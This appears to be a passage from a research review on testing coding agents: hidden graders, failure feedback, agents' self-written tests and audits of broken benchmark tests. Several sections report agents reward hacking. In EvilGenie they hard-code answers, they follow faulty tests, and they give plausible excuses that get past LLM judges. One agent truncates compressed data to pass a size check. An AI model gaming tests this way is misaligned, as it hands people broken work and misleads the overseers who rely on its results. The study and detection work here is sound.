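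The table compares one attempt per chain in each condition. "Requests completed" refers to the run without messages.

| Model | Requests completed | Chains completed, no message | Chains completed, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.8% | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 60.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 51.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 51.1% | 53.9% |
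| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9% | 51.1% | 67.1% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 74.2% | 48.9% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 46.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 71.8% | 45.7% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 45.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 38.2% | 44.6% |
| Average | 74.1% | 50.6% | 59.4% |

Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain was statistically clear for seven of the ten models but small and uncertain for the three GPT models. GLM-5.3 gained the most, at 22.1 points, but its baseline attempt was unusually poor. Compared with its 51.2% average over eight attempts without messages, the gain would be about 17 points.

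With the repairs, the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. The agent starts its repair without the conversation in which it wrote the code, so it has to work out the design again before changing it. The repairs also added 47 to 294 model calls per chain.

Because the message comes with an extra repair round, some of the benefit could come from the extra work. Starting a fresh conversation on the faulty code without a message did not help with the next request, so the restart alone does not explain the benefit. But that comparison did not give the agent an extra round to recheck its submission without a failure message. A separate experiment gives some idea of how much the message's accuracy matters. On 100 chains, in which each agent kept the same conversation throughout, Cuadron and Gupta also sent the failure message after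 a random share of correct submissions.

| Model | No messages | Accurate messages | 10% of correct work rejected | 50% of correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 44% | 60% | 58% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 64% | 64% | 53% |

The agents did more repair work as false alarms became more common but completed fewer chains, so extra effort seems to explain little of the gain.

These experiments also provide rough values for the earlier formula. The illustration used 60% for *r*, the chance that an agent repairs a wrong patch after a true alarm, and 30% for *d*, the chance that it breaks a right one after a false alarm. In continuing conversations, agents repaired 29% to 45% of misses after the bare message and broke fewer than 2% of correct submissions after false alarms. In new conversations, they broke correct work more often after false alarms, in 3.5% to 11.4% of repair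 rounds. But a wrong test does more harm than a bare false alarm, because it gives the agent a particular wrong behaviour to copy.

### Naming the failing test

In continuing conversations, adding the names of the failing tests to the message raised the repair rate from 30.0% to 46.4% for GPT-5.6 and from 29.5% to 46.8% for Kimi K3.

With repeated bare rejections, GPT-5.6 needed about four rounds to reach the repair rate it achieved in one round with test names, and Kimi K3 needed about three. After eight rounds, more than 40% of the misses remained.

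The difference was larger when each repair began in a new conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of misses in one round when told which tests had failed, and 16.8% when told only that its work had been rejected. For GPT-6.1-sol, the figures were 37.1% and 12.6%. Even after four rounds without the test names, neither model had repaired as many misses as it did in one round with them. Repairs made with the test names also broke existing behaviour more often, in about 12% of rounds for each model, because they changed more code.

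### Leaving earlier tests in the project

In ordinary development, the tests for one feature usually stay in the project and help catch later changes that break it. BOBA-Bench never adds its hidden tests to the agent's repository, so the agent can't rely on them when it adds the next feature. An agent could write and keep its own tests, but in the closer look at 600 submissions, agents wrote a test file before only 10% of the accepted submissions and 22% of the misses, even counting temporary files.

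An earlier version of one experiment shows how much the missing tests might help. Cuadron and Gupta gave models code that had passed the tests for every earlier request, then asked for the next change. One run kept the developers' tests for those earlier requests in the repository, and the other left them out. The fail-to-pass tests for the new request were hidden in both runs.

When GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 could see the earlier tests, their success rate on the next request rose by four to five percentage points. They succeeded about 93% to 95% of the time without those tests, so the gain removed most of the remaining failures. The gain was about the same whether a human or the agent had written the earlier code.

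The gain has two likely explanations, which the comparison cannot separate. The agent could run the tests to check that it had not broken earlier work, which would be a fair benefit of keeping regression tests. It could also learn from them names, function signatures and conventions that the next set of hidden tests assumed but that its specification might lack.

Only GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 had clean runs in both conditions. GLM-5.2 did four to five points worse with visible tests, but a technical problem affected that run. Kimi K3's results can't be used for this comparison either, because of a different serving setup. The gains for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 still suggest that BOBA-Bench's chain scores underestimate how well agents would do in a project that keeps good tests.

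### Withholding some test cases

A designer can also show most of the test cases and secretly withhold the rest. *EvilGenie* does this to detect cheating on 154 contest problems, because a solution that passes every visible case but fails a withheld one may have hard-coded the visible answers. It tested GPT-5 in Codex, Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI.

This happened in 14 of the 462 runs. Human reviewers judged seven of these to be reward hacking. Three more used a heuristic, a shortcut that handles many inputs without solving the general problem. The other four were honest attempts, of which three used an algorithm that was too slow and one missed an edge case. So only about half of the runs flagged by the withheld cases were deliberate cheating.

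The withheld tests also missed some bad solutions. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed every visible and withheld case because the original test suite covered the problem poorly. Withheld tests drawn at random from that suite have the same gaps. For example, if no test in the duration task contained spaces, withholding 30% of the tests could not reveal a parser that failed on spaces.

Other attempts at cheating failed even the visible tests, so checking only solutions that passed those tests would have missed them. A language model judge that read the problem and the submitted code did better. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case. The withheld tests added so little to detection that the later runs, with models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, used only the judge. But human reviewers did not check every unflagged solution,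 so the judge may have missed some cheating.

The judge may be less successful on larger projects. When Zhong and colleagues used language models to look for known cheating, the models detected 86% to 89% of it on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. Some agents had given plausible reasons for following the faulty test, such as compatibility with older code. A convincing explanation does not change the result of a withheld test, so withheld tests may be more useful in larger projects than they were here.

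On the problems with sound tests, hard-coded solutions never passed every test, so the withheld cases still protected the score even though they added little to detection. The withheld cases could not have discouraged cheating in these runs because the agents did not know about them.

### When a visible test is wrong

Agents are most likely to cheat on visible tests when those tests reject correct answers. Nine of the problems in *EvilGenie* had tests that contradicted the specification or accepted only one of several valid outputs. Codex cheated on four of the nine, Claude on three and Gemini on two. On the other 145 problems, reviewers found one clear case of reward hacking by Codex, three by Claude and one by Gemini.

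These rates are much higher than those Zhong and colleagues found on altered contest problems with a similar set of tools, which were about 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Nine problems are too few for a precise comparison. The kind of fault may also matter, since *EvilGenie* suggests that agents may be more willing to hard-code another correct answer than a wrong one.

An agent can also follow a wrong test without meaning to cheat. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, studied models that write a program, see the result of one failing test and revise their code. One example had four public tests, two of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The model's original program passed the two correct public tests and all 16 hidden tests. After receiving feedback from one of the wrong tests, the model changed its program to satisfy that test,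 and the revised program passed only one of the 16 hidden tests.

The feedback reported only one failure, not how many other tests had passed. If the model had known that its program passed 18 of the 20 tests, it might have suspected that the two failing tests were wrong. Chen and colleagues found the same tendency to follow incorrect results in both open and proprietary models. The models did so by hard-coding the wrong answer for a particular input or by violating a constraint in the problem. Training on examples with wrong feedback made the models less likely to follow it.

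BOBA-Bench contains an accidental case of the same problem. Earlier requests had changed how a library for reading and writing a configuration language should print a name. The hidden tests matched the new format, but two old tests in the repository still required a colon after the name. While working on an unrelated request, Claude Fable 5 noticed these old tests failing. It confirmed that they had failed before it began, added the colon so that everything would pass, and broke two hidden tests from the earlier requests. The repository's tests were outdated only because the benchmark kept their replacements hidden.

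Accurate feedback usually helps. Chen and colleagues report that their version of Qwen3 8B solved 26.8% of LiveCodeBench problems with its first program and 34.9% after three rounds of revision. Their system shows the model results from the easiest test cases and hides the harder ones. Once the program passes all the visible cases, the system prompts the model to re-examine it with the hidden cases in mind. Designers who show agents only some of the tests therefore have particular reason to check those tests for errors, because agents will revise working code to satisfy them.

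### Why fixed models cannot show a new habit

These experiments show that access to the grading tests changes what an agent achieves. Without access, agents have little chance to fit their code to bad tests, but they also lose information that helps them finish legitimate work. Even one accurate pass-or-fail result restores part of that help. However, hiding the grader during an evaluation does not reward the model for testing well, and what the model does in one attempt does not change how it approaches the next.

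Each request in BOBA-Bench starts a new conversation, so the agents' frequent testing must have come from their earlier training or from the instructions and tools they received. The benchmark cannot show whether hidden graders in that training were responsible. Zhong and colleagues' comparison of access levels measures passes and cheating, but not what agents chose to test under each condition.

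A future training experiment could use BOBA-Bench to measure how well a passing local run distinguishes correct submissions from silent misses. At present, it barely distinguishes them. If training with a hidden grader teaches agents to choose better checks, a passing run should distinguish them better when the trained models attempt new tasks under the same conditions. The experiment should also compare overall failure rates, because better tests can prevent agents from submitting mistakes.

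## What agents' self-written tests contain and achieve

Agents' own checks are not yet a good substitute for a hidden grader. Models that write many test files do not solve more tasks than models that write few, and a wrong patch often passes the agent's own tests because the agent based both on the same misreading. But agents solve more tasks when their tests cover each requirement separately, or when they can also use tests that someone else wrote.

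### Five thousand runs on SWE-bench Verified

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 3,000 were public runs by models from the six leading families on a leaderboard in December 2025. All used mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that gives the model only a bash terminal. Its prompt recommends testing edge cases but lets the model decide whether and how to do so. For the other 2,000 runs, the researchers changed the prompt to encourage or discourage writing test files.

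They counted a test file whenever an agent wrote a Python file with a name such as `test_parser.py`.

| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files on only 12 tasks, yet it scored within three points of Claude Opus 4.5. The three models that wrote test files most often solved the fewest tasks, but the models differ in too many other ways for this to show that the files did harm. Within each model, the difference between solved and unsolved tasks was smaller. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files on 84.9% of the tasks it solved and 79.7% of those it didn't, and Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on about 98% of both.

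Agents that wrote test files ran them an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed and 4.82 times on tasks they solved. This is probably because harder tasks take more attempts, so the number of test runs partly reflects difficulty.

The figure for GPT-5.2 leaves out existing tests and short checks typed into the terminal, so the model could have tested its patches a good deal without creating a file.

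### Printing instead of asserting

A test file can check a result or just display it. The first draft of the duration parser returns 0 for `"90s"`, so `assert parse_duration("90s") == 90` stops with an error. The line `print(parse_duration("90s"))` displays the 0 and finishes normally, so the agent has to notice that the value is wrong.

Agents' test files contained about five times as many statements that printed a runtime value as assertions. Across five models, there were 44,196 such print statements and 8,796 assertions. A sixth model, GPT-5.2, wrote too few test files to analyse. Prints outnumbered assertions for each of the five models, on both solved and unsolved tasks. Most prints showed a function's result, an intermediate value or a field of an object.

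Prints can be useful, especially when an agent is looking for the cause of a failure and doesn't yet know what to check. But a print doesn't include the expected value. An agent that hasn't worked out what "90s" should give may overlook the 0, and a script that only prints finishes successfully whatever values the code returns. Chen and colleagues didn't trace which outputs led agents to change their code, so the counts don't show how often printing exposed a mistake.

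Between 51.5% and 59.7% of each model's assertions required one exact value. Only 3.5% to 9.2% allowed a range or an approximate value, or checked for an error. The hidden test for "1h30x" falls in this smaller group because it requires a `ValueError`.

### Asking for more test files or fewer

Chen and colleagues then asked two models that had written fewer test files to write at least one per task. They removed the advice about edge cases for two models that had written many, and told those models not to write new test files or scripts. The "tasks changed" column gives the share of tasks on which the model started or stopped writing test files as asked.

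| Model | New instruction | Tasks changed | Solved before | Solved after | Change in points (95% interval) | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | 0 (−2.8 to 2.8) | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −1.0 (−3.4 to 1.4) | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −2.6 (−6.4 to 1.2) | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −1.8 (−5.8 to 2.2) | −32.9% |

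None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant, but writing fewer files greatly reduced token use. Kimi K2 Thinking read about half as many tokens per task without them. GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks under both prompts, gaining 27 and losing 27 others. One run per prompt is not enough to tell how much of that change came from the instruction and how much from ordinary variation between runs.

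The result is easy to overstate. The comparison covers only test files, not all testing, because agents under either prompt could still run existing tests or inline checks. Some of the original runs also used a different release of the harness or a different route to the model. The intervals are also wide enough to include a useful effect. Kimi K2 Thinking's, for example, extends to a loss of 6.4 points. With the other illustrative values used earlier, an agent would lose that much by giving up a test that catches about a third of its wrong patches.

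There is also slight evidence of a real loss. On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it failed 49 that it had solved before and solved 28 that it had failed. This may exaggerate the loss, because the comparison selects tasks by what happened in the first run. DeepSeek had solved 63% of the tasks on which it wrote test files and 40% of the others, so the selected runs may include some lucky successes that would have failed on any repeat.

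### What a passing self-test predicts

Self-written tests can stand in for the grader only if patches that pass them usually pass the hidden tests too. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) classified the first passing self-test in 893 runs by Qwen3.6-27B according to what the agent had executed.

| First passing self-test | Share of runs | Patch passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| The test file or module where the hidden tests belong | 52% | 72% |
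| Other tests in the repository | 21% | 60% |
| Only the agent's own script | 5% | 60% |
| Unclear | 22% | 70% |

A pass was more trustworthy when the agent ran the right part of the test suite, but 28% of those patches still failed. The agent's own scripts did no better than unrelated repository tests, though the scripts account for only about 45 runs.

The relationship between passing self-tests and passing hidden tests was weaker in the multi-stage FeatureArc benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that agents passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour in 52.7% of stages that ended with a passing self-test, 45.2% of stages that ended with a failing one, and 50.4% of all stages. The gap between passing and failing self-tests shrinks to five percentage points when comparing only agents on the same stage of the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. Similarly, a passing local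 run in BOBA-Bench made almost no difference to the chance of failure.

In FeatureArc, what agents' tests covered predicted success better than whether those tests passed. On the same stages, agents whose checks exercised every stated criterion succeeded 50.4% of the time, compared with 38.5% for agents whose checks exercised only some. Some of this 12-point gap may arise because agents that read the criteria closely also write better code. Agents still failed 45% of the stages where they checked every criterion.

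### When the test repeats the misreading

An agent that misreads the specification can overlook the same input in its code and its tests, as with the parser that required both hours and minutes. It can also test the right input but expect the wrong result. For example, an agent that believes the parser should skip unrecognised text may write a test that expects 3600 for "1h30x", and the faulty code will pass. In either case, the errors in the code and the test are correlated, so passing the test adds much less confidence than passing an independent check would.

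Konstantinou and colleagues, who reported the detection rates of 14% and 25% given earlier, also measured how often tests triggered a fault by trying an input on which the wrong code and the reference solution behaved differently. To detect the fault, a test also needs the correct expected result. Tests written from the task description alone detected the most faults but often triggered the fewest. Models that had seen the faulty code therefore often wrote tests whose inputs exposed the fault but whose expected results were wrong.

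Even when the descriptions were made vaguer, tests based on them alone detected 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more faults than tests based on the original descriptions and the code. An agent might therefore make its tests somewhat more independent of its code by writing the tests first.

Agents can also repeat naming and interface errors in their own tests. If an agent calls its function `parse_time`, its own test will use that name and pass, but every hidden test that calls `parse_duration` will fail. Of the 1,304 failed stages in FeatureArc, 236 failed because the hidden tests would not compile with the agent's code. Agents caused 228 of these failures, mostly through mismatched interfaces such as missing names or wrong parameter types. About three-quarters of the missing names appeared in the current specification or an earlier one, so the agents could have checked them.

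*VerifierBench* (2026) describes a similar problem when agents write graders for other agents' work. Of 16 graders that imposed a requirement the task did not justify, eight had passed self-tests that used only solutions meeting that requirement. In a separate case, a grader written by Qwen3.7 Plus treated an omitted optional argument as empty instead of using the documented default. Every valid solution in its self-tests supplied the argument, so the tests never triggered the mistake.

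*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that drawing the expected results from the written specification improved fault detection, though the tests remained unreliable. Agents do better when their tests are more independent of the code being tested and they have a source of correct answers. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), agents received a contest problem and a correct solution but never saw the submissions they were testing. Their tests exposed buggy submissions that the official tests had accepted. A coding agent whose grading tests are hidden has no such solution, so it has to find another reference, as the model trained by Mehta and colleagues did with its manufactured solutions.

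### Fitting the code to a generated test

An agent that treats a narrow test as the definition of success can produce a patch that passes only that test. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) calls this test overfitting and measures it on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, one system wrote a patch, and another using the same model wrote a test from the issue and the original code without seeing the patch. If the patch failed the test, the model could revise either the patch or the test, up to 15 times.

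| Result | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patches that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the official tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Further patches that passed after revision | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the official tests | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |

Most patches that passed the agent's own tests only after revision were wrong. Revision may not explain all of their higher failure rate, because the first patch or the test had been wrong on these tasks, which suggests the tasks were probably harder. Still, revision achieved little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried it on 220 tasks and produced eight correct patches, but one of them had already been correct before revision, and revision broke two other patches that had been correct, for a net gain of five tasks.

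In one example, Django's admin site displayed JSON data in Python's format. The generated test covered only one ordinary value. The model revised its patch to convert values to JSON and show an empty placeholder when conversion failed. This passed the generated test, but the official test also included a value that cannot be converted and required the site to show it as plain text.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the generated test from the model and telling it only whether its patch had passed. Under this setup, 18 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the generated test, but 13 of them failed the official tests. The sample is small, but it provides no evidence that hiding a narrow test stops a model from fitting its code to that test. When the model could target the official tests for the issue, only 13 of the 223 patches that passed them broke existing behaviour, so the main weakness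 was in the generated tests.

Both models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the same kind of failure appears with a 2026 model. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4 on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, replacing the agent's bug-reproduction step with each of three specialised test generators in turn. The original agent solved 74 bugs, and the three modified versions solved 71, 71 and 73. These differences are too small to show harm, but there was no overall benefit. Even on the bugs where the generated test was a valid fail-to-pass test, the number solved changed by only −1, 0 and +2.

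Guo and colleagues found that valid tests repeatedly failed to help because they covered only part of the bug. In another Django issue, the admin site showed Chinese characters as escape codes. The bug affected both an editable form and a read-only page, which used different code. The generated test covered only the form. The agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted a patch that left the read-only page broken.

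### Better tests and better uses of them

Guo and colleagues built SWE-Doctor in response. The system first lists the behaviours that the issue requires and writes a test for each. It then runs the tests in a debugger, where a model can pause the program and inspect its values, and records where the fault seems to lie. Finally, mini-SWE-agent writes the patch using the requirements and the diagnosis, and checks the patch against both before submitting. The system uses failing tests mainly as evidence about the bug rather than as a target to satisfy.

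Guo and colleagues compared it with plain mini-SWE-agent on Python bugs, averaging over five models.

| Benchmark | Bugs | Solved by mini-SWE-agent | Solved by SWE-Doctor | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 436 | 73.7% | 75.7% | $0.23, rising to $0.43 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 107 | 50.5% | 59.4% | $0.52, rising to $0.64 |

The value of the extra testing depends on the tasks. Each additional bug solved cost about $10 on SWE-bench Verified, where the basic agent already solved most bugs, but about $1.35 on SWE-bench Pro. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a check is worth less when more first patches are correct.

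To separate the effects of the tests from those of the diagnosis, Guo and colleagues ran reduced versions with GPT-5.4-mini on 50 bugs from SWE-bench Pro. The full system solved 56%. It solved 48% without the debugging stage, and 46% to 48% depending on which existing test generator replaced its own. Plain mini-SWE-agent solved 44%. An eight-point difference is only four bugs, so the ranking of the reduced versions means little.

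The diagnosis seemed to help most when the tests were wrong. When the generated tests failed even on the reference solution, the full system solved 53.1% of the bugs, compared with 40.6% for both plain mini-SWE-agent and the version without debugging. A wrong test can still run the faulty code and show what happens inside it. The values that agents print in their own scripts may help in a similar way, which is another reason not to dismiss prints as failed attempts at assertions.

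An agent can also make better use of tests that already exist. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) introduces TestPrune, which selects the few existing tests most relevant to an issue. A model identifies the functions that probably contain the fault and the test files likely to run them. TestPrune then measures which lines of those functions each test runs and repeatedly selects the tests that cover the most lines. The selection is on average over 1,000 times smaller than the full test suite.

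With these tests as context, a system called Otter reproduced 6.2% to 9.0% more issues. Three repair systems solved 8.0% to 12.9% more issues when they used the selected tests to choose or refine patches. These gains are relative, so a system that solved 50% of issues would reach 54% to 56%. Selecting the tests added $0.02 per issue with GPT-4o and $0.05 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but two of the repair systems cost less to run overall.

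People wrote the existing tests before the agent saw the issue, so the tests are not affected by any misreading on the agent's part. For the same reason, they rarely cover the newly reported fault, so TestPrune also uses them as models for new tests. Whether an agent can learn this strategy in training depends on the environment, because some designers remove the existing tests closest to the requested change.

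The quality of tests also separates stronger models from weaker ones. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 90 tasks in which they write tests for existing, working code. It runs each agent's tests on that code, then again after replacing the relevant part with a stub that does nothing. The tests should pass the first time and fail the second. A language model also checks whether they cover the situations that human experts listed. The better models wrote fewer but more precise tests that covered the specific gaps.

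Even strong models wrote tests that the stub could pass. In one task, the program processed incoming email, and the stub always returned 0. GPT-5.4's test used messages that the program had already seen, for which 0 is correct. The reference solution used unread messages and checked that the program marked them as read, so the stub failed. In the duration task, a test that `parse_duration("0s")` returns 0 would have the same weakness. Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents usually tested what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or should leave unchanged.

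*SWE Atlas* measures a different skill from checking one's own patch, because the agent knows that the code works and can read the expected results from it. Models that wrote fewer tests tended to write better ones, but this pattern comes from comparing a handful of models, so telling a weak model to write fewer tests would not necessarily improve its tests.

### Measuring the habit

Several common measures of testing would give credit to an agent that had barely checked its work.

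| Measure | How the duration agent could score well |
|---|---|
| Test files written | Write a file that prints the result for "1h30m" |
| Number of test runs | Run that file ten times |
| Passing final test | Check only "1h30m" |
| Wrong patches rejected | Write a test that no patch can pass |

These measures can still be informative, for instance when an agent writes few test files, includes no inline checks and runs no existing tests. But interpreting them requires some evidence that the tests can distinguish correct code from incorrect code. *FrogNano* (2026) describes the training of a small coding agent and includes an audit that looks for assertions that cannot fail and for claims of success without a passing run. Such an audit can remove empty tests from the count, but a test that can fail may still miss every mistake the agent makes.

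The most informative measure is how many of its own errors an agent catches and repairs. To collect it without telling the agent anything about the grader, a trainer can save a copy of the code whenever the agent runs a test, then run the hidden tests on those copies after the rollout ends. This gives the detection, false alarm, repair and breakage rates used in the earlier formula.

Existing results show that agents' weakness lies in detecting their own errors. In *Done, But Still Working*, 25% to 34% of the mini-SWE-agent runs that passed a self-test did so with a patch that failed the hidden tests, and only 2% to 6% later reached a patch that passed. In FeatureArc, agents noticed an error from an earlier stage in only 50 (about 5%) of the stages that followed a failure, but repaired it in 34 of those 50. Cao and colleagues also found that detection was the weak point when agents wrote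 runtime checks for their own programs. When a program had access to its own outcome, such as a score, those checks did worse than a one-line rule based on that outcome.

Comparisons of a model before and after training have to use the number of repairs per wrong draft, because a model that writes better first drafts has fewer mistakes to repair.

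## Audits of hidden tests and the tasks they grade

The studies of agents' own tests all used the hidden tests to judge correctness. Audits of popular coding benchmarks have found many errors in those tests, which reject some correct solutions and accept some incorrect ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, mostly in ways that make correct solutions fail. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that about a third of the solutions accepted on five benchmarks violate the specification.

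### Wrong tests, weak tests and unstated requirements

A hidden test can misgrade a solution because of one of three faults:

- A wrong test contradicts the specification, like the one that expects 0 for "1h30x".
- A weak test leaves out something the specification requires, such as ignoring spaces.
- An unstated requirement is a detail that would be fair to test if the specification mentioned it, such as the name of a new function.

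Running the tests on the reference solution reveals few of these faults. The reference solution passes weak tests, already contains the unstated details, and passes a wrong test whenever it makes the same mistake.

One task in SWE-bench Verified shows why unstated requirements are the only flaw that hiding the tests makes worse. The issue asks for pyreverse, a tool that draws class diagrams from Python code, to read type hints. The developers' fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name, but the issue never mentions it. OpenAI points out that an agent can solve the problem without a function of that name. Without that function, Python cannot load the test file, so none of its tests run and the solution fails.

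An agent that could read the test file would see the name in the import line, use it, and pass with a solution that was no less correct. If the file is hidden, the agent may never discover the name, however thoroughly it tests its diagrams.

As the duration task showed, hiding a test does not do the same harm when the test is wrong or weak. Reading a wrong test helps an agent only if it is willing to break the feature to pass, and an agent that reads a weak test learns what it can skip.

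### Tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified had already been screened once for faults like this. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. When progress on those 500 slowed, OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. Another team rechecked every problem an engineer flagged.

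| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce particular implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functionality missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The `get_annotation` task belongs in the first row, and a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, belongs in the second. SymPy's developers fixed three bugs in one function with a single change, and their tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

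OpenAI chose these problems because o3 struggled with them, and a faulty test is one reason a model might struggle, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Those are less likely to have tests that reject every reasonable solution, since o3 solved them consistently, but their tests could still be weak.

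After this audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. This time it screened all 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, agents explored the repository and ran code before a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 (34.1%). The estimate of about 30% lies between these counts. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate excludes any broken tasks among them.

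OpenAI's "broken" label covers more than false rejection. It includes tasks with overly strict tests, incomplete prompts or misleading prompts, but also tasks whose tests check too little of the requested feature. The engineers chose this last problem as the main one in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews.

Models still pass some of the broken tasks. The best pass rate that OpenAI reports for SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, which leaves about 144 failures. Even if all of those were on broken tasks, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents identified. The agents labeled about 30 tasks as having weak tests, so weak tests can explain only some of these passes. To pass the other broken tasks, the model must have matched details missing from the prompt, by following the project's conventions, by luck or from memory.

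A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes an audit of the entire benchmark by one person, who judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The post reports similar problems, including tests that require the exact class names the developers used.

### Tests that accept wrong solutions

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a weak test for `PolyFit`, a function in the plotting library seaborn that fits a polynomial curve to data. The task was to make the function handle missing values. A correct fix ignores any point whose *x* or *y* is missing. One agent's patch instead removed missing values from the *x* and *y* lists separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths.

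| Data (– means missing) | Lists after the patch removes missing values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 1, –, 3, 4; *y* = 2, –, 6, 8 | *x* = 1, 3, 4; *y* = 2, 6, 8 | Correct curve |
| *x* = 1, –, 3, 4; *y* = 2, 4, 6, 8 | *x* = 1, 3, 4; *y* = 2, 4, 6, 8 | Error |
| *x* = 1, –, 3, 4; *y* = 2, 4, –, 8 | *x* = 1, 3, 4; *y* = 2, 4, 8 | Wrong curve, because 3 is paired with 4 |

The official test used only data with missing values in both lists, as in the first row, so the patch passed. The UTBoost system added a test where only *x* had missing values, and the patch failed it.

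UTBoost had GPT-4o write such extra tests for tasks that at least one agent had solved. It ran them on the reference solution and on the agents' accepted patches, and two of the researchers examined every difference in the results. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Later audits used stronger models and searched more thoroughly.

| Audit | Accepted solutions checked | Judged wrong |
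|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, on the 26 tasks with weak tests | 584 | 92 (15.7%) |
| SWE-ABS, on SWE-bench Verified | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| TestJack, on five benchmarks | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) |

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write tests for the code that each fix affects. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed, along with new tests to reject them. On the same 11,041 patches, UTBoost's tests rejected only 105, so the number of wrong solutions an audit finds depends heavily on its method. The SWE-ABS tests lowered the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16.5 on a sample from the harder SWE-bench Pro, so the harder tasks did not have better tests.

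A stronger test can introduce an unstated requirement. When Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand, they found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests that required details specific to the reference solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the figures above. Excluding those 53 tasks would reduce the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

Their leading example is also open to dispute. The task is to make Django pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The official test uses a text password. The stronger test also uses passwords that are not text, and it rejected 25 patches that don't convert them. If the issue never mentions such passwords, an agent's developer could reasonably call the conversion an unstated requirement.

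TestJack tries to avoid this by deciding separately what a test should check and whether its expected result is right. An agent lists the requirements in the prompt and writes tests for those that a solution may violate. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes and the solution under review fails. A second agent then decides, from the prompt and not from the reference solution, whether the task requires the tested behaviour. In one task, the official test checked only that one compressed snapshot was smaller than another. The coding agent had cut bytes off the compressed data until it was small enough, and its solution was accepted even though nothing could decompress the resulting file.

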